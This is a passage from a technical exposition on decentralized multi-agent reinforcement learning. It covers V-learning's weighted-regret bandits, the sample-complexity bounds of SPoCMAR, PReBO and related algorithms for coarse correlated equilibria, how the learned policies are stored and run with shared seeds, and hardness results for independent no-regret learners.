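The bandit at (open, 1) receives a loss of (2 − 0 − 1)/2 = 0.5. At step 2 the driver earns 0 again, and V_up(jammed, 2) falls to 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.

In episode 2, the same thing happens, but the estimate for the jammed state is now 0.1. The learning rate is α_2 = 3/4, and the bonus is 0.1/√2 = 0.07:

V_raw(open, 1) = 1/4 · 1.1 + 3/4 · (0 + 0.1 + 0.07) = 0.40

The loss is now (2 − 0 − 0.1)/2 = 0.95. Both drivers took the same actions and received the same rewards as before, yet the loss has almost doubled because the driver has since learned how bad the jammed state is. An adversarial bandit algorithm allows for such changes, while one that assumed a fixed distribution of losses for each action would have no guarantee here.

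The bonus in this example is too small. Against a driver who goes half the time, stopping at step 1 is worth 1, so an estimate of 0.40 is far too low. Even without the constant and the logarithm, the formula √(H^3 · A_i / n) gives a bonus of 4/√n for this game. With that bonus, V_up(open, 1) would still be at its cap of 2 after both collisions.

### Why a table of states is enough

Player i's table V_up has H · S entries, and its bandits together keep H · S · A_i running totals. Neither number depends on how many joint actions there are, unlike the size of a joint Q-table. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021) adds that a decentralized player couldn't fill in a joint Q-table anyway, because it doesn't see the others' actions.

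Nash-VI and Nash Q-learning need the Q-table to choose actions because it contains the payoffs of the matrix game at each state. In V-learning, the bandits choose actions based directly on the losses the player experiences.

However, the value of a state also changes as the players learn, so it isn't obvious what V_up estimates. Writing out the third operation for n visits gives

V_raw(s, h) = Σ_j w_n(j) · [ r_j + V_up,j(s'_j, h+1) + bonus_j ]

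where j runs over the visits, V_up,j is the table at the time of visit j, and the weights are

w_n(j) = α_j · (1 − α_{j+1}) · ... · (1 − α_n)

The weights add up to 1 and favour recent visits. For H = 2 and four visits, they are 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, from oldest to newest. V_raw is therefore a weighted average over past visits. When the players run their output policy, they pick one of these visits with probabilities equal to the same weights and repeat what they did then. Apart from the bonuses, V_up therefore estimates the value of this mixture, even though no player followed it while learning.

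### Weighted regret

Because V_raw weights the visits unequally, the bandits have to perform well under the same weights. Ordinary regret treats all rounds alike. A player could have low ordinary regret at a state thanks to good choices long ago, and still have done badly on the recent visits that dominate V_raw. Jin and colleagues therefore require low weighted regret. Let p_j be the bandit's probabilities on visit j, and l_j(b) the expected loss of action b on that visit, given how the others were playing. The weighted regret after n visits is

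max over b of Σ_j w_n(j) · [ Σ_c p_j(c) · l_j(c) − l_j(b) ]

Any bandit algorithm that keeps this quantity small, with high probability and after every number of visits, will do. Jin and colleagues use follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a family of algorithms that includes EXP3. After each visit, the bandit at (s, h) updates a total for each action and computes new probabilities:

L(b) ← (1 − α_n) · L(b) + α_n · est_n(b)

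p(b) is proportional to exp(−(η_n / α_n) · L(b))

The loss estimates est_n(b) are those of EXP3-IX, which uses implicit exploration. If α_n were 1/n, L(b) would be the ordinary average of the estimates and L(b)/α_n would be their sum, so the algorithm would be EXP3-IX with a learning rate η_n that shrinks over time.

With η_n = √(H · ln(A_i) / (A_i · n)), Jin and colleagues prove that the weighted regret is at most

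10 · √(H · A_i · ln(A_i/δ) / n)

This is the usual rate for a bandit algorithm after n/H rounds instead of n, because only about the last n/H visits carry much weight, as in Nash Q-learning.

Neither Jin and colleagues nor Mao and Başar could find an existing analysis of this bandit problem, because it combines three requirements. The regret is weighted. The learning rate must change over time, since a player doesn't know in advance how often it will visit a state. And the bound must hold with high probability, since the proof needs all H · S bandits to succeed after every visit.

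For a CE, the players need low weighted swap regret instead. Jin and colleagues achieve this with Blum and Mansour's construction, which runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. The resulting bound is larger by a factor of √A_i.

### Why the output is an equilibrium

The proof for CCE uses the estimate V_up and a matching lower estimate V_low to bound what each player could gain by deviating from the output policy, as in the analysis of Nash-VI.

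V_up has to be at least what player i could earn by deviating while the others follow their part of the mixture. The argument works backwards from the end of the episode, where both quantities are 0. Suppose the claim holds at step h + 1. At step h, the others repeat what they did on a past visit j, which they draw with probability w_n(j). Player i doesn't know which visit they have drawn, so the best it can do now is to choose the action b that maximizes the weighted average of

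r + (the best it can earn from the next state)

By assumption, V_up at step h + 1 is at least the term in brackets, so the deviation earns at most the weighted average of r + V_up for the best fixed action. The bandit's weighted regret limits how far this average can exceed the same average for the actions the player chose. Since the losses were divided by H, the difference is at most H times the weighted regret, or about √(H^3 · A_i / n). Random noise in the rewards and next states adds up to about √(H^3/n). The bonus is just large enough to cover both, so V_up is an upper bound at step h too.

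V_low follows the same update as V_up, but starts at 0 and subtracts the bonus. It is at most what player i earns under the output policy, so the gap between V_up and V_low at the initial state bounds each player's gain from deviating. The players never compute V_low because only the proof needs it. Since a general game has no single equilibrium value to compare V_up with, Mao and Başar compare it with the value of the output policy.

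What remains is to show that the gap gets small. Let G_h be the sum, over all K episodes, of the gaps at the states that the players pass through at step h. Ignoring constants in front of the bonuses, the update rule gives

G_h ≤ H · S + (1 + 1/H) · G_{h+1} + (the sum of the bonuses at step h)

The term H · S covers first visits, where no data exists yet. The factor 1 + 1/H comes from the learning rate. A gap at step h + 1 affects the estimate for the preceding state once the player visits that state, and its weight shrinks with every later visit. For H = 2, the weights for the first visit are 1, 1/4, 1/10, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 3/2. In general, the weights for each visit add up to 1 + 1/H.

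Over H steps, the errors therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is always below 2.72. With an ordinary average, the first visit would have weight 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on as visits accumulate. These weights sum to more than 7 after 1,000 visits, and the sum keeps growing. Multiplying such a factor over H steps would make the bound exponential in H.

The bonuses at one step add up as in the counting argument for Nash-VI, but the K visits are now spread over S states instead of S · A_1 · A_2 cells. The total is largest if every state gets an equal share, and is then about 2 · √(H^3 · S · A_max · K). Adding this up over H steps and dividing by K gives

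average gap ≤ constant · √(H^5 · S · A_max / K)

which falls below ε once K is about H^5 · S · A_max / ε².

### How many episodes V-learning needs

Jin and colleagues prove the following bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Equilibrium | Games | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | any number of players, any rewards | H^5 · S · A_max / ε² |
| Nash | two players, zero-sum | H^5 · S · A_max / ε² |
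| CE | any number of players, any rewards | H^5 · S · A_max² / ε² |

The number of players appears only inside a logarithm. With H = S = 1, the bounds for CCE and CE match those for bandit learning in one-shot games. For ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible total reward), the formula gives 10^8 episodes for a CCE and 10^9 for a CE, while the many-player version of Nash-VI needs about 10^18.

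The bound for Nash equilibria follows from the one for CCE because, in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' marginal policies from an approximate CCE form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

V-learning's bounds grow with S, whereas the many-player bound for Nash-VI grows with S². Bai and colleagues explain that this kind of update helps because it uses each sample only once, to update an estimate with a table V_up that doesn't depend on that sample. Nash-VI reuses old data to recompute its tables, so the errors in its transition estimates and its values are statistically dependent.

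For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues also propose a monotonic version. It changes only the truncation, so that V_up can never rise:

V_up(s, h) ← min{ V_raw(s, h), V_up(s, h), H + 1 − h }

All Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value, and V_up stays above it with high probability, so the lowest estimate so far is the most accurate. The bound on the number of episodes stays the same, but the players can now output Markov policies. The argument doesn't apply to other games.

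### Where the two extra factors of H come from

Any algorithm needs at least about H^3 · S · A_max / ε² episodes, and the bounds for CCE and zero-sum Nash equilibria are larger than this by a factor of H². Their total factor of H^5 comes from the bonus. The squared bonus is H^3 · A_i / n, which has a factor of H² because values range from 0 to H, and another factor of H because only about n/H of the visits carry much weight. Adding up the bonuses over H steps multiplies the number of episodes by another H².

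Favouring recent visits therefore adds one factor of H to the bound. Single-player Q-learning uses the same learning rate and also has an extra factor of H. Its bound is H^4 · S · A / ε² episodes, compared with H^3 · S · A / ε² for the best model-based method.

The other extra factor arises because V-learning's bonus allows for the full range of values at every step. Nash-VI avoids this factor by basing its bonus on variance. Jin and colleagues suggest that V-learning could avoid it too, using a regret bound that shrinks when the losses are small. With its current bounds, V-learning is worse than older methods for a single player, and it becomes useful only when the alternative is to learn about joint actions.

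### From two players to many

The early version of V-learning that Bai and colleagues published in 2020, for two-player zero-sum games, was called Nash V-learning. Its bound was H^6 · S · (A_1 + A_2) / ε² episodes. The later improvement to H^5 required only a different learning rate for the bandits. One part of the weighted regret is about

(H/n) · ln(A_i) / η_n

Bai and colleagues used η_n = √(ln(A_i) / (A_i · n)), which makes this term proportional to H/√n. Multiplying η_n by √H, as in the earlier formula, reduces the term to √(H/n). This shrinks the bonus by a factor of √H and the number of episodes by a factor of H. Song and colleagues took this parameter choice from work by Yi Tian and colleagues on playing against opponents whose actions the learner can't see.

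In October 2021, three groups independently extended the method to many players and arbitrary rewards:

| | Episodes for a CCE | Episodes for a CE | Bandit algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | H^5 · S · A_max / ε² | H^6 · S · A_max² / ε² | FTRL, with a version for swap regret |
| Mao and Başar | H^6 · S · A_max / ε² | – | stabilized online mirror descent |
| Jin and colleagues | H^5 · S · A_max / ε² | H^5 · S · A_max² / ε² | any with low weighted regret |

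Song and colleagues attribute their extra factor of H for CE to a slightly different algorithm for swap regret. Jin and colleagues' main addition is to separate V-learning from the bandit algorithm inside it, so that a better bandit algorithm would immediately give a better bound.

Mao and Başar's bandit algorithm, online mirror descent, adjusts the previous probabilities after each visit instead of recomputing them from running totals. The two methods can be equivalent when the learning rate is fixed, but an earlier impossibility result shows that if the rate shrinks over time, the regret of online mirror descent can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Mao and Başar avoid this by mixing a small share of the uniform distribution into the probabilities after every update.

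### Replacing the weights by stages

Weighted regret is the most awkward part of V-learning. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2021) avoid it in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by dividing the visits to each state and step into stages. The first stage lasts H visits, and each later stage is 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before, rounded down. For H = 10, the stages last 10, 11, 12, 13 visits and so on.

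During a stage, the player leaves V_up(s, h) unchanged and runs EXP3 with implicit exploration at (s, h). When the stage ends, it sets

V_up(s, h) ← min{ average of r + V_up(s', h+1) over the stage + bonus, H + 1 − h }

It then discards the data, resets the bandit to equal probabilities, and begins the next stage. All visits within a stage have the same weight, so a bound on ordinary regret is enough, and any standard bandit algorithm works with its existing proof. Mao and colleagues obtain the same bounds as Jin and colleagues, H^5 · S · A_max / ε² episodes for a CCE and H^5 · S · A_max² / ε² for a CE.

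The bounds agree because a stage has almost the same effect as the learning rate α_n. Once the stages are long, the latest one contains about 1/(H + 1) of all visits so far. With H = 10 and 1,100 visits, V_up depends on roughly the last 100. The bonus is about H · √(A_i / n'), where n' is the length of the stage. Since n' ≈ n/H, this is again √(H^3 · A_i / n). So the stages simplify the proof but don't remove either of the extra factors of H.

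Stages also make a player's surroundings somewhat more stable, since its estimate for a state stays fixed for a while. The surroundings still change within a stage, because the other players' probabilities keep changing and the estimates for the next states may change too. A drawback is that the player goes back to choosing actions uniformly at random at the start of every stage, even in a state it has visited thousands of times.

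The stages grow at the same rate in every game, however erratic the players' behaviour is. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) makes this rate adaptive. Each player also receives an aggregate signal and measures how much it fluctuates during a stage. The more it fluctuates, the longer the next stage, so the player collects more samples before changing its value estimate. Using the aggregate signal goes slightly beyond strictly decoupled learning.

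Mao and colleagues tested stage-based V-learning in simulations of two Markov games, GoodState and BoxPushing, and averaged the results over 20 runs. V-learning got higher rewards than independent Q-learning, in which each player runs single-agent Q-learning and ignores the others. In some cases its rewards came close to those of a central controller that chose all the players' actions.

The players' current policies also stabilized and earned high rewards, although the theory covers only the output policy, which mixes earlier ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the final policies directly, but two games are little evidence for a general pattern. The simulations also measured only the players' rewards, which can be high even when the players aren't at an equilibrium, since one of them might still gain by deviating.

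## Storing and running the learned policy

V-learning's guarantee covers a mixture of the action probabilities the players used throughout training, not the final ones. Running this mixture takes some bookkeeping.

### Replaying past visits

Jin and colleagues define the output policy by the way the players run it. Suppose they trained for K episodes. To play a new episode, they first draw a training episode k uniformly at random. At each step h, they then do the following:

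1. Observe the current state s, and count the visits n that they made to s at step h before episode k.
2. Draw one of these visits, choosing visit j with probability w_n(j), the weight that this visit has in V-learning's value estimate.
3. Replace k with the episode in which that visit took place.
4. Draw an action from the probabilities that the bandit at (s, h) had at the start of episode k, and play it.

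The players carry the new k over to the next step, so each draw takes them further back into their training history.

Suppose the drivers at the junction avoided a collision in their first three training episodes, so they found the junction open at both steps each time. They now draw k = 4. The state "open" at step 1 has three earlier visits, which for H = 2 have weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, from oldest to newest.

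| Episode repeated at step 1 | Probability | Episode repeated at step 2, if the junction is open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 (probability 0.75) or 1 (probability 0.25) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | none, as there is no earlier visit |

In the last row, the drivers have nothing to repeat, so they can take any action. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because V_up still had its highest possible value at that point in training.

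The draws are nested this way because of how V-learning estimates values. On visit j, the player updated its estimate with r + V_up(s', h+1), using V_up as it stood in that episode. The table's entry for s' estimated the value of a mixture of the policies used on earlier visits to s'. If the players continued from some other episode, V_up would no longer estimate the value of what they do.

The learning rate also affects how far back in training the players' actions come from. Suppose a game has one state and ten steps, and the players start from episode 1,000,000. With V-learning's weights, each draw multiplies the episode number by 11/12 on average, so at the last step the players repeat what they did around episode 420,000. If all visits had equal weight, each draw would halve the number on average, and at the last step the players would repeat what they did around episode 1,000, when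 they had hardly learned anything.

### Why the players need the same seed

At every step, all the players must draw the same visit j to repeat. They see the same states, so their visit counts agree, and a common random seed is enough to make their draws match. In Jin and colleagues' method, the players therefore need one round of communication before they run the policy, to broadcast the seed.

Suppose that at step 1 of episode 2, driver 1 always went and driver 2 always stopped, and that they did the opposite in episode 3. With a common seed, the drivers never collide when they repeat either episode. With separate seeds, there is a 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18 probability that driver 1 repeats episode 2 while driver 2 repeats episode 3, in which case both go. The value estimates from training don't account for such combinations.

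The seed can be short. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that log2(K) shared bits, rounded up, are enough to choose among K ways of acting independently. The traffic light needs one bit, and choosing among a million training episodes takes 20. V-learning makes H + 1 such choices per episode, so a ten-step episode needs a few hundred bits.

In V-learning, the players need a shared seed only to extract the equilibrium after training, which is why *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) describes the dependence on shared randomness as mild. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can even run the output policy with separate seeds.

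### Dependence on history

The output policy isn't Markov. At the junction, the drivers' probabilities at step 2 depend on which episode they repeated at step 1. In longer games, the probabilities also depend on all the states along the way, because the visit counts depend on those states. A player that loses track of k mid-episode can't continue correctly.

A deviating player's best response may also depend on the history, because by watching what the others do at step 1, it can guess which episode they are repeating and predict what they will do at step 2. Jin and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because their proof lets the deviating player respond optimally to each past visit separately from the next step onwards. This is at least as good for that player as guessing the visit correctly every time.

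### What the players have to store

Jin and colleagues calculate that the players together store H · S · K · (A_1 + ... + A_m) numbers, a full set of probabilities for each of the K episodes. A general correlated Markov policy has a probability for every joint action at every state and step, so it takes H · S · A_1 · ... · A_m numbers. The table compares the two totals for ten actions per player, H = 10, S = 100 and K = 10^8. V-learning's bound gives this K for ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

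| Players | V-learning's output | General correlated policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 · 10^12 | 10^5 |
| 10 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| 20 | 2 · 10^13 | 10^23 |

So V-learning saves memory only when there are more than about ten players. Each episode changes the probabilities at only one state per step, so the players can save just those changes and reduce the count by a factor of S. Ten players would still need to store 10^11 numbers, which is a lot for a game with 100 states.

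### Monotonic V-learning

In two-player zero-sum games, the players can avoid storing the history by using monotonic V-learning, in which V_up never rises. For each state and step, player 1 finds the last visit at which player 2's estimate V_up fell and averages its own past probabilities up to that visit, with the usual weights w_n(j). Player 2 does the same using player 1's estimate.

Each player uses the other's estimate because it bounds what the other could gain. When player 2's V_up last fell, it was an upper bound on what player 2 could earn against player 1's average up to that visit, so player 1 plays that average.

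The result is an ordinary Markov policy with H · S · A_i numbers for player i, or 10,000 in the example above. At the end, however, the players have to tell each other when their estimates last fell, so Jin and colleagues don't consider this version fully decentralized.

### Learning backwards with SPoCMAR

In general games, the corresponding goal is a Markov CCE. The players still correlate their actions, but they use fresh shared randomness at every step, and what they do depends only on the current state and step. (A stationary policy would be simpler because it ignores the step too, but computing one is intractable in general.) If the players know the game, a Markov CCE is easy to compute by working backwards from the last step. The many-player version of Nash-VI can learn one in an unknown game, but it needs a number of samples that grows with the product of the action counts.

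Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, gave the first algorithm that learns a Markov CCE without needing a number of samples that grows with the product of the players' action counts. It is called SPoCMAR, for "Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax".

V-learning's output depends on history because the players learn at all steps at once, which keeps changing the values of the next states. SPoCMAR finishes step h + 1 before it starts on step h, so the values of the next states are fixed and a plain average over visits is enough.

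This creates a new problem. To learn at step h, the players have to reach the relevant states at that step, but they haven't yet learned what to do at the steps before it. SPoCMAR therefore keeps a policy cover, a collection of earlier policies that between them reach the states the players know how to reach. It calls a pair of a state and a step well-visited if the cover contains a policy for reaching it. At first there are no such pairs. The algorithm then proceeds in stages:

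1. Start at the last step, h = H, with new bandits at every state.
2. For each policy in the cover for step h, and also for uniformly random play, run a batch of episodes. In each episode, the players follow the chosen policy for the first h − 1 steps and use their bandits at step h.
3. At a well-visited pair, give the bandit the usual loss [H − r − V(s', h+1)] / H, and set V(s, h) to the average of r + V(s', h+1). At any other pair, act as if the players had earned the highest possible reward from there on, and set V(s, h) = H + 1 − h.
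4. Record the joint actions that the players took at each state. The new policy at step h picks one of these records uniformly at random.
5. Repeat this for h − 1, and so on down to step 1. The result is a complete Markov policy.
6. Play this policy for a number of episodes and count how often it reaches each pair. If it reaches a new pair in at least a fraction p of the episodes, mark the pair as well-visited, add the policy to the cover and begin another stage. If there is no new pair, stop and return the policy.

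At the junction, every action looks equally good in the first stage because all values are at their maximum, so both drivers choose at random at step 1 and collide in about a quarter of episodes. If p is 0.1, all pairs the drivers can reach are well-visited after this stage. In the second stage, they first learn at step 2 that the jammed state is worth 0, and only then return to step 1. A collision now has a loss of (2 − 0 − 0)/2 = 1 every time, whereas under V-learning this loss changed while the drivers were learning. The second stage finds no new pairs, so the algorithm stops.

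The high values in the third operation come from Rmax, an older algorithm that uses them to encourage exploration. The proof also relies on them. It compares the real game with an optimistic version in which players earn the maximum reward forever once they leave the well-visited pairs. The bandits' low regret makes the output an approximate CCE of the optimistic game. A player who deviates earns no more in the real game than in the optimistic one. Players who follow the policy earn almost the same in both, since the stopping rule ensures that they rarely leave the well-visited pairs. So no player can gain much by deviating in the real game.

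### The cost of rarely visited states

Daskalakis and colleagues prove a bound of

H^10 · S^3 · A_max / ε³ episodes

The third factor of 1/ε comes from states the players rarely reach. There are H · S pairs of a step and a state, and the output policy may reach each pair that isn't well-visited with probability up to about p. Reaching one changes the total reward by at most H, so p must be about ε/(H² · S) to keep the error below ε. A bandit needs on the order of 1/ε² visits to a state. If the cover reaches the state in only a fraction p of the episodes, those visits take 1/(p · ε²) episodes, which is proportional to S/ε³. For H = 10, S = 100 and ε = 1, p is about 0.0001, and each visit to such a state can take 10,000 episodes.

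The other two factors of S arise because there can be up to H · S stages, and each must go through up to S policies for every step.

For the ten-player game in the storage example, the formula gives 10^17 episodes for SPoCMAR, a billion times as many as V-learning needs and a tenth as many as Nash-VI needs. At ε = 0.1, SPoCMAR and Nash-VI both need 10^20, so avoiding the product of the action counts saves no episodes with ten players. With 20 players, Nash-VI needs ten billion times as many episodes as SPoCMAR.

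SPoCMAR also requires shared randomness during training, because the players have to run the policies in the cover together. They don't need to exchange messages. Each player stores its own action from every recorded visit, and they all use the common random bits to pick the same record. Since all players see the same states, they also agree on which pairs are well-visited.

### Replaying past policies

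Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, reduced the bound to

H^6 · S² · A_max / ε² episodes

Their paper is mainly about linear function approximation, but it includes an algorithm, PReBO, for games with few states. Like SPoCMAR, PReBO learns backwards and uses earlier policies to reach each step, but it treats rarely visited states differently and adds policies to its list at different points.

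PReBO doesn't need a threshold p. It adds a bonus to every value estimate, which is large for states with few visits, and it draws on all the earlier policies at once, each in proportion to the number of episodes recorded for it. Suppose that the players run N episodes to learn at step h, and that they reach state s with probability d(s). They then visit it about d(s) · N times, so the bonus is about H · √(A_max / (d(s) · N)). But an error at s matters only when the players get there, which again happens with probability d(s). The contribution of s to the total error is therefore about

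d(s) · H · √(A_max / (d(s) · N)) = H · √(A_max · d(s) / N)

A state that the players reach once in 10,000 episodes contributes only a hundredth as much as one they always reach. SPoCMAR uses most of its episodes to get accurate values for rarely reached states, while PReBO can leave those values inaccurate.

Summing over the states gives at most H · √(S · A_max / N), and summing over the H steps gives at most H² · √(S · A_max / N). This bound falls below ε once N reaches about H^4 · S · A_max / ε².

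The calculation assumes that the earlier policies reach each state about as often as the new one does. PReBO checks this by playing the new policy and counting the visits. When the new visits to some state match the number already in the data, the players add the policy to their list and start learning again from the last step. Each restart roughly doubles the visits to at least one pair of state and step, so H · S rounds are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Each round uses N episodes for each of the H steps, so the total is H · (H · S) · N episodes, which gives the bound above.

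PReBO needs H · S times as many episodes as V-learning. Learning backwards avoids the extra factor of H that V-learning incurs by favouring recent visits, but the repeated rounds and the separate batches for each step multiply the number of episodes by H² · S.

Cui and colleagues also use PReBO to learn a Markov CE, which takes H^6 · S² · A_max² / ε² episodes. They describe this as the first efficient method for Markov CE whose episode count does not grow with the product of the agents' action counts.

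Wang, Liu and colleagues independently found the same bound for Markov CCE in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023). The basic version of their algorithm adds a new policy in every iteration and replays all the earlier ones. It needs about 1/ε² iterations, each with up to 1/ε² episodes, so the total number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴. Their accelerated version, AVLPR, changes the policy only about log(1/ε) times, which reduces the growth to 1/ε².

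### Comparing the costs

The numbers in the fourth column are for ten players with ten actions each, H = 10, S = 100 and ε = 1, and they omit constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Output | Episodes for a CCE | Example | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | depends on history | H^5 · S · A_max / ε² | 10^8 | common seed when running the policy |
| PReBO | Markov | H^6 · S² · A_max / ε² | 10^11 | common seed during training too |
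| AVLPR | Markov | H^6 · S² · A_max / ε² | 10^11 | common seed during training too, and a few short messages |
| SPoCMAR | Markov | H^10 · S^3 · A_max / ε³ | 10^17 | common seed during training too |
| Nash-VI for many players | Markov | H^4 · S² · A_1 · ... · A_m / ε² | 10^18 | central control |

Cui and colleagues list SPoCMAR's bound with H^11, but the original theorem has H^10.

In PReBO, the players need no messages to decide when to add a policy, because the decision depends only on the states, which everyone can see. Wang and colleagues let the players communicate briefly for the same kind of decision. However, PReBO stops only when the gap between the upper and lower value estimates is small for every player. Each player knows only its own gap, so the players would presumably have to tell one another whether theirs is small enough, which takes one bit per player in each round.

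A Markov CCE from these algorithms is easier to run than V-learning's output, but it still takes a lot of storage. At each state, PReBO's policy is an average over all the visits in the final round, and the players use a common random number to pick one. In the example, that round has N = 10^7 episodes for each step, so each player stores about 10^9 numbers, compared with about 10^10 for V-learning's output if the players save only the changes. The main advantage of the Markov policy is therefore that it doesn't depend on history, and a thousand times as many training episodes is a lot to require for this if the players can keep track of k.

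### Work since 2025

No later algorithm appears to have improved on these bounds for general games. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which a player's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as their total. Even with this extra structure, its bound is the same as V-learning's, H^5 · S · A_max / ε² episodes, and it lists tighter bounds as future work. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* has the same bound. Its output is still a nested mixture that the players run with a common seed, although they draw uniformly from the visits in the previous stage instead of using the weights w_n(j).

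Other recent work has different aims. Yorulmaz and Başar's faster rate is measured in iterations, not episodes. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) continues the work on large state spaces. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies players who learn without coordination, and its guarantee is sub-exponential instead of polynomial.

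The best upper bound for learning a Markov CCE is still a factor of H^3 · S above the general lower bound. That lower bound also applies to history-dependent policies, so the gap could mean either that Markov policies are inherently harder to learn or that existing algorithms use more samples than necessary.

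## What independent learners cannot achieve

V-learning's players need a special output policy and a common seed to play an equilibrium. Bandit learners in a one-shot game don't need such a policy, because the average of what they played during learning is already a CCE. This isn't true in general for Markov games, where it would mean that every player did nearly as well during training as any fixed policy could have. Probably no efficient algorithm can make it true.

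Suppose the players follow the joint policies π^1, ..., π^T in T episodes. Player i's regret is

max over π_i' of Σ_t [ V_i(π_i', π_-i^t) − V_i(π^t) ]

As in a one-shot game, the average of the players' own play is an ε-approximate CCE exactly when no player's regret exceeds ε · T. But the deviation π_i' can now depend on what happened earlier in the episode, which makes low regret much harder to achieve.

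Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade give a small example in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, shown here with the rewards doubled. The game has one state and two steps, and each player has actions 1 and 2. Player 1 earns 1 at the first step if player 2 plays action 1, and 1 at the second step if both players choose the same action. Suppose player 2 plays action 1 at both steps in half of the episodes and action 2 at both steps in the other half. Every Markov policy then earns player 1 an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 per episode. A policy with memory can infer player 2's action from the first reward and copy it at the second step, which earns an average of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. So player 1 can have no regret against any Markov policy and still have an average regret of 0.5 against a policy with memory.

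### Opponents who can do anything

EXP3 keeps a player's regret low however the other players behave. No algorithm can do this in Markov games without a number of episodes exponential in H. Suppose an opponent has chosen a secret code of 30 binary digits. The learner enters one digit per step, and at the end the opponent takes an action that gives the learner a reward of 1 if the code was right and 0 otherwise. The best fixed policy enters the code and gets a reward of 1 in every episode. The learner gets no hint until it has entered the whole code correctly, and there are about a billion codes to try.

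Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that the regret over K episodes can be on the order of min(K, 2^H), even when the opponent plays one fixed policy and the game has a constant number of states and actions. Their opponent has a memory, which lets it imitate any environment with hidden information. If the opponent has no memory but picks one of H Markov policies at random in every episode, the regret can still be on the order of min(K, 2^H)/H, because the learner doesn't know which policy it is facing. These limits are statistical, so they hold even for learners with unlimited computing power.

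If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can keep its regret against Markov policies down to about √(H^4 · S² · A_1 · A_2 · K). But Liu, Wang and Jin show that achieving low regret is still computationally hard, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent draws its policies from a small known set. And if regret is measured against policies that depend on history, it can again be exponential in H.

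Earlier algorithms had a weaker goal, which was to earn only the Nash value of a zero-sum game. This protects the learner but doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the Nash value is 0. But if the opponent plays rock in the first half of the rounds and paper in the second, always playing paper wins half the rounds and ties the rest.

Policy regret is a stricter notion that also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that minimizing it is also statistically hard, but that regret of order √T is possible under a structural assumption about the opponent's responses. Some steps of its algorithms are computationally inefficient.

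### When everyone runs the same algorithm

Players who want to find an equilibrium together don't need protection against arbitrary opponents. It would be enough to have an algorithm that gives every player low regret when all of them use it. Foster, Golowich and Kakade prove three results against this:

| Players | Policies in each episode | Is the game known? | What the algorithm lacks | Assumption |
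|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Markov | yes | computing time | PPAD problems have no efficient algorithm |
| 3 | any | yes | computing time | the same, for randomized algorithms |
| m + 1 | any | no | samples: it needs 2^Ω(m) queries | none |

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is finding an end of a path in a huge graph where every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. One node has an arrow out but none in, so the path that starts there must end somewhere. A short program returns the neighbours of any node, but there are exponentially many nodes, so following the path can take exponentially long. Nobody knows a method that is efficient on every such graph. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would solve every PPAD problem efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-hard.

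In the first two results, the algorithm has a complete description of the game and can even control all the players centrally. Sequences with low regret exist, since players who repeat a Nash equilibrium in every episode have no regret, but finding one is hard. With a fixed number of players, the game has only polynomially many parameters and the players can estimate all of them, so the difficulty is not due to the number of samples needed.

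The third result is statistical. Each query returns the exact rewards and next-state distribution for a chosen state and joint action, which is more than a simulator provides. Even so, the learner needs 2^Ω(m) queries to bring every player's average regret below a constant divided by m, unless the sequence has exponentially many episodes. In a one-shot game, the number of rounds bandit learners need barely depends on m.

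### How low regret would reveal a Nash equilibrium

All three proofs are about sparse CCE, meaning a CCE that is a mixture of a small number of product policies. Players who learn independently use a product policy in every episode, so if they all have low regret after T episodes, they have found a CCE that mixes only T product policies. For two players with Markov policies, one can turn such a CCE into a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game in three steps:

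1. Take a one-shot game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find. Build a Markov game in which the players repeat it for N rounds per episode, with payoffs scaled down so that they total at most 1. After each round, an extra step shows both players what the other did, and the game then returns to the same state.
2. Run the supposed low-regret algorithm on this Markov game to get T joint policies.
3. Each policy contains a pair of independent strategies for each round. Check all T · N pairs and return one that is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Checking a pair is easy.

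To see why at least one pair passes, suppose that none does. Then in every round, at least one player could gain by changing its action if it knew the other's strategy. A deviating player doesn't know which of the T policies its opponent is repeating, but it can infer this from the opponent's actions. It starts with a weight of 1/T on each policy. After every round, it multiplies each weight by the probability that policy gave to the opponent's action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It predicts the opponent's next action from the weighted average of the policies and plays the best response to that prediction.

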